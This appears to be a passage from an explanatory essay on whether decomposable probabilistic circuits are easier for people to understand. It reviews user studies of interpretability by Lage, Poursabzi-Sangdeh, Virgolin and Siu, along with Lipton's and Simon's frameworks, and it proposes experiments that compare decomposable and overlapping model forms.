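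Unlike the attribute names alone, the circuit can show how much a prediction depends on an attribute, because it can leave the attribute out by summing over its values. Decomposability and smoothness make this sum exact and fast to compute. For traffic signs, leaving out colour or shape lowered accuracy only slightly, while leaving out the symbol or the text lowered it a lot. This makes sense, since two speed limit signs can't be told apart without the number.

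Some other advantages don't depend on the circuit's structure. Chen and colleagues prove that the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the errors for the attributes plus twice the error of the circuit. If four attributes each have an error of 0.01 and the circuit has an error of 0.02, the total is at most 0.08. The same proof would work for any model of the joint distribution. Chen and colleagues also found the combination of attributes that contributed most to a prediction by trying every combination, which is feasible because there are few attributes.

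The attribute names may also be misleading. Chen and colleagues describe the network that recognises the attributes as a black box, and warn that it could respond to an image's background instead of the intended attribute. The last stage of training adds to this risk because it adjusts the network and the circuit together to predict the class, with no term that rewards correct attributes. An output called "colour" could therefore stop representing colour. For animals, this stage raised the accuracy of the circuit built from written rules from 23.5% to 68.5%.

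To check for such problems, Chen and colleagues measured how often, in correct predictions, the attribute combination that contributed most to the prediction matched the image's true attributes. The rate was close to 100% in nearly every case. It was noticeably lower for the animal circuit built from written rules, which they attribute to the circuit missing some links between attributes and classes. A change in what the attribute outputs represent could also lower the rate, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

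## From guaranteed parts to human understanding

A circuit can pass every structural check and still be unreadable. To find out whether decomposability helps people understand a model, we need tasks they can do only if they understand it.

### Three tests of understanding

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people three such tasks. In simulation, they read an explanation and predict the model's output for a given input. In verification, they check a proposed output. In the counterfactual task, they decide whether changing one input would make a correct output wrong or a wrong one correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also tested whether people notice a model's large mistakes. A person who understands a model should therefore be able to predict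 its outputs, predict the effect of a change and find an error.

Someone who understands the traffic circuit can work out that a jam on the bridge raises the probability of a tunnel jam from 0.35 to 0.5. They can also predict that increasing the weight of the rain branch from 0.5 to 0.8 would make the probability of a bridge jam 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the probability of a tunnel jam in rain were mistyped as 0.06 instead of 0.6, they would notice that the tunnel jams less often in rain than in dry weather.

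People can sometimes do these tasks without any explanation, by guessing or by using what they already know. Barez and colleagues therefore propose measuring the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If 70% of predictions are right with an explanation and 55% without one, the explanation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. The same comparison has been proposed for the share of errors that people fix.

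### Understanding the whole and understanding the parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, two ideas that people often combine. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which Lipton takes to mean working through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable in Lipton's sense if every part has an intuitive explanation.

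A model can be decomposable without being simulatable, or simulatable without being decomposable. A decision tree with 10,000 nodes, each a plain medical question, has meaningful parts, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. A person can easily calculate a short formula with inputs named V1, V2 and V3 but can't tell what it is about. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a model with explainable parts as simulatable only if a person can also reason about it as a whole. But it treats every simulatable model as decomposable, which seems wrong for the formula with anonymous inputs.

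Readers can misinterpret even parts with familiar names. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who took the weight to be the effect of vaccination could get the direction wrong.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's framework but redefines decomposability as the ability to analyse a model's components independently. This is closer to the rule for product nodes. It also drops the requirement that the components mean anything to a person, so a circuit over pixels could meet this definition but fail Lipton's.

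### Why weak interactions help

*The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a reason to expect separate parts to help people understand a system. It calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible.

Simon's main example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. Suppose it has two rooms with two cubicles each, starting at 10 and 30 degrees in one room and 0 and 20 in the other. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between each cubicle and its neighbour through the wall at a rate of 0.01. After t hours, the differences within each room are multiplied by e^(−2t), and the difference between the rooms' averages is multiplied by e^(−0.02t). After three hours, the cubicles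 within each room differ by 0.05 degrees, while the rooms' averages still differ by 9.4 degrees.

In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, each room affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the whole building. Simon argues that this is largely why people can understand complex systems at all. Someone studying how two nations interact doesn't have to study how each citizen of one interacts with each citizen of the other.

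The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, calls this a little optimistic. Links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict even when there are few of them. Simon was also unsure whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether they notice only its hierarchical parts and miss the rest.

Decomposability in a probabilistic circuit is both stricter and looser than Simon's property. The children of a product node don't interact at all within their branch, but their variables can be strongly dependent across the whole distribution, as Rain and Umbrella are. Simon's explanation therefore doesn't automatically apply.

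His point about averages applies better to circuits. In a structured circuit, a group of variables affects the rest of the calculation only through the outputs of the nodes for that group. Each block in the parity circuit has two such outputs, which a reader can use to summarize the block, as a thermometer summarizes a room. A large image circuit can have thousands of outputs for each group, too many to make the circuit much easier to follow.

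### The argument from disjoint parts

The case for thinking that decomposability makes models understandable can be set out in five steps:

1. Every product node splits its variables into disjoint groups.
2. A person can therefore study each part alone.
3. Each part means something to that person.
4. The parts are few enough, and combine simply enough, for the person to hold them in mind together.
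5. The person can therefore understand the whole model.

A scope check settles the first step and reliably shows which variables a part ignores. The best objection is that this establishes very little, since even a circuit that splits its variables at random passes. Anything more about the part has to come from the rest of the argument.

### Can a person study one part alone?

In the Rain and Umbrella circuit, observing an umbrella makes rain more likely because it raises the probability of the high branch from 0.5 to 0.9. The Rain inputs themselves don't change, so someone who studied only those inputs couldn't predict the new probability of rain.

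A defender of the argument can reply that the umbrella affects rain only by changing the probabilities of the branches. The reader must track one extra number, the probability of the high branch, and can ignore everything else about umbrellas. This is a good reply for two branches, but it gets weaker as the number of branches grows.

Being able to check each part separately also matters. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Blind search would take an average of fifty billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The dials are equally separate in both cases, but the burglar can use that separation only when a click confirms each setting.

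A circuit's parts are easier to check separately when its branches have names. The traffic circuit gives the bridge a 0.8 probability of jamming in rain, and anyone with records of rainy days can check this number without looking at the tunnel. The branches of the Rain and Umbrella circuit are unnamed. Which days belong to its high branch depends on the probabilities of both variables, so a person can't test the Rain input without relying on the rest of the circuit. Studying parts alone therefore works best when the contexts are observable.

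### Do the parts mean anything?

The scope rule applies whatever the variables are. A designer can add meaning by choosing familiar variables, as Chen and colleagues did for traffic signs, and grouping them sensibly.

Translating a circuit into rules about observed variables is another way to give it meaning. Karanam and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can interpret its variables, structure and parameters. They argue that their trees of rules qualify because the trees contain no hidden variables and their labels are logical statements about observed ones. This is a reasonable argument about what a reader would see, but it isn't evidence that readers can use that information. Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that what readers see and what they can use can differ a lot.

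### How many parts can a person hold in mind?

Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be large if it is already familiar. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA.

Their experiments tested what happens when the items are new. Participants read short sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on earlier knowledge. In a typical rule, an alien in certain conditions wanted certain kinds of food. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how many times conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts were defined. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long on any one question. The table shows the estimated change in the time taken to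 reach a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

Each new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. Readers were faster when a long condition stayed inside the rules than when they had to look up its name in a separate definition. This was the most surprising result, since the researchers had expected names to help.

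None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions told people to put accuracy first. But people were slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation, so being able to follow a model from input to output doesn't guarantee an equally good grasp of what would happen if something changed.

For a person reading a probabilistic circuit, each hidden choice is a new concept. The silhouette circuit that Vergari and colleagues examined has 1,821 sum nodes. At six seconds each, a reader would need three hours to answer a single question, assuming the trend continues far beyond the five concepts in the experiment. The parity circuit is much easier to read because the same two concepts, even and odd, recur in every block, while the silhouette circuit has little repetition of this kind. Simon counts such repetition among the main reasons complex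 systems can have short descriptions. For example, all proteins are built from about twenty amino acids.

How the parts combine also matters. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, surveyed 334 people about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or graph. The others asked how it behaved as one variable changed, for example whether it could become negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted this score with

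79.1 − 0.2 L − 0.5 P − 3.4 F − 4.5 N,

where L is the number of symbols, P is the number of operations, F is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines and square roots), and N is the number of times one of these acts directly on another. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has seven symbols and three operations, and scores 76.2. The shorter sin(cos(x)) scores 66.2.

On this measure, a probabilistic circuit has an advantage over a neural network because, above its inputs, it only adds and multiplies. But longer formulas still score lower. Taken literally, the equation gives a score of zero to any formula with about 88 additions and multiplications, and real circuits can have millions. This extrapolates from small formulas, and even among those the equation explains only about half of the variation.

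The researchers pooled survey answers about interpreting the parts of a formula with answers about calculating the whole, so their equation can't show whether people who can do the first can also do the second.

### Paths, queries and summaries

The strongest objection to the argument is that a circuit for 20 variables can have 524,288 combinations of choices, more than anyone could hold in mind.

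One reply is that a person may not need all the parts at once. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have over a million leaves, but each prediction follows only one path. Similarly, when every variable is observed, a person could trace the one active set of branches in a deterministic circuit by hand. This doesn't work for circuits without determinism, or when some variables are unobserved, which is when a circuit's exact marginals are most useful.

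Another reply is that people can query the circuit instead of reading it. A clinician could enter a patient's age and symptoms, get an exact probability, then change one symptom and query it again. Such queries are useful, and someone who already suspects an error can use them to confirm it.

Marginal queries are less helpful for finding errors that nobody suspects. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which may be true, false or unobserved, there are 3²⁰ possible marginals, about 3.5 billion, so the user has to know which ones are worth asking about. Someone who can get every answer from a computer but can't anticipate any of them also fails the simulation test.

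It is hard to make a summary both short and complete. The rules that Karanam and colleagues extracted are short enough to read, but they leave out most of a circuit's product nodes, so predictions based on the rules may differ from what the circuit computes. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kulesza and others, in which complete explanations were important for helping people build an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

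### Do people who understand the parts catch mistakes?

Suppose a model avoids all these problems. It has two named inputs and adds their separate contributions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested such a model in four experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants either saw how much each feature added to the price or saw the model as a black box. All versions made the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

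People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its output. This is good evidence that a small model with visible, separate parts is easier to simulate. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the inside of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, and their own price estimates were the least accurate.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd combination, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with typical US prices.

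Too much information seems to have been the cause. People with a transparent model did better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between transparent and black-box models.

This result matters for decomposability because the mistake is visible only when a person considers bathrooms and bedrooms together. Each term in the linear model depends on a single feature, much as each child of a product node depends on its own variables. A large amount for each bathroom looks plausible in isolation, and so does the size of the apartment. Studying parts one at a time may therefore draw attention away from errors in how they combine. The experiment doesn't prove this, since the black-box versions were linear too and the researchers didn't compare separate features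 with interacting ones.

Exact meanings don't guarantee understanding either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formal specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses precisely defined symbols to express rules such as "reach the flag before a certain time and never touch an opponent". Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

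They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to accept specifications, so they were fairly accurate on the valid ones and usually wrong on those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but neither the specification's complexity nor presenting it as indented text or a decision tree made a significant difference. The range of complexity was narrow, though, at 17 to 49 symbols.

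An older experiment that Siu and colleagues describe shows where some of the difficulty may lie. Students on a formal specification course interpreted individual symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Knowing what each symbol means is apparently easier than working out what several symbols imply together, which is a direct problem for anyone who expects meaningful parts to make the whole understandable.

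Siu and colleagues also checked 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### Readers of neural circuits

Neural network researchers face the same gap between finding a structure and making it readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that even after someone has found and verified a neural circuit, making it legible to humans still takes much work. Their program groups features with similar causes and effects into "supernodes", and it automatically reproduced an earlier human analysis of how a model recalls state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to write feature descriptions, which otherwise takes people a lot of work.

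Such tools should save researchers time, but that would not show that the resulting graphs help a reader predict what a model will do. Several of the interpretability scores for neurons and subcomponents also come from language models rather than people, and a language model may be able to use a description that a person finds useless, or fail to use one that a person finds helpful. People did make the successful predictions about the bracket circuit, but only after they had spent a day working it out.

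Barez and colleagues recommend testing explanations on human readers. People would see an explanation and then predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, identify the cause of an error, or propose a fix, and researchers would compare their results with those of people who had no explanation. Researchers would also ask several people to describe the same feature separately and check whether they agree. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, or the other way round. They also warn against rewarding persuasive explanations that nobody has checked for faithfulness. A probabilistic circuit has an advantage in faithfulness because the circuit a person reads is the model itself.

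### An experiment on disjoint variables

The experiments by Lage, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Siu, Virgolin and their colleagues varied size, visibility and presentation, but none tested scope partitions directly by varying whether a model's parts had separate variables. Hayete and Bienkowska's 2004 study came closer. Lage and colleagues mention that it found a preference for decision trees that split on one variable at a time, but a preference doesn't show that people understand those trees better.

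A direct test would show people the same distribution in two forms of equal size. The traffic example is suitable. The decomposable form has a rain branch and a dry branch, with separate probabilities for the bridge and the tunnel in each. The overlapping form multiplies two tables,

p(weather, bridge) × p(tunnel | weather),

and both tables involve the weather. Each form needs five free numbers, and they give identical answers to every question. The only difference is whether the factors share a variable.

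Half of the readers in each group would see the variables' real names, and the other half would see letters. After the same training, all of them would predict a probability, predict the effect of changing one number, and look for a planted error. Some errors should affect a single number, and others should be detectable only from a combination of numbers, like the extra bathrooms. Another group would get no explanation, to measure how much people can guess from what they know about traffic.

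If the decomposable form helps even when the variables are letters, the division itself is useful. If it helps only when the variables have meaningful names, readers need those names to benefit from the division. If it helps people predict outputs but makes them worse at finding errors in combinations, the division has a drawback that structural checks can't detect. Repeating the test with 6 and 12 variables would show whether any benefit persists as the number of contexts grows. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group, each answering one question, to reliably detect a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%.

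A second experiment could test whether the choice of groups affects understanding. Suppose a house has eight light switches in four rooms, and the number switched on is always even. Every variable tree gives an equally small circuit for this rule, so researchers could group the switches by room for some readers and at random for others without changing the circuit's size or its probabilities. Any difference in understanding would then come from the grouping.
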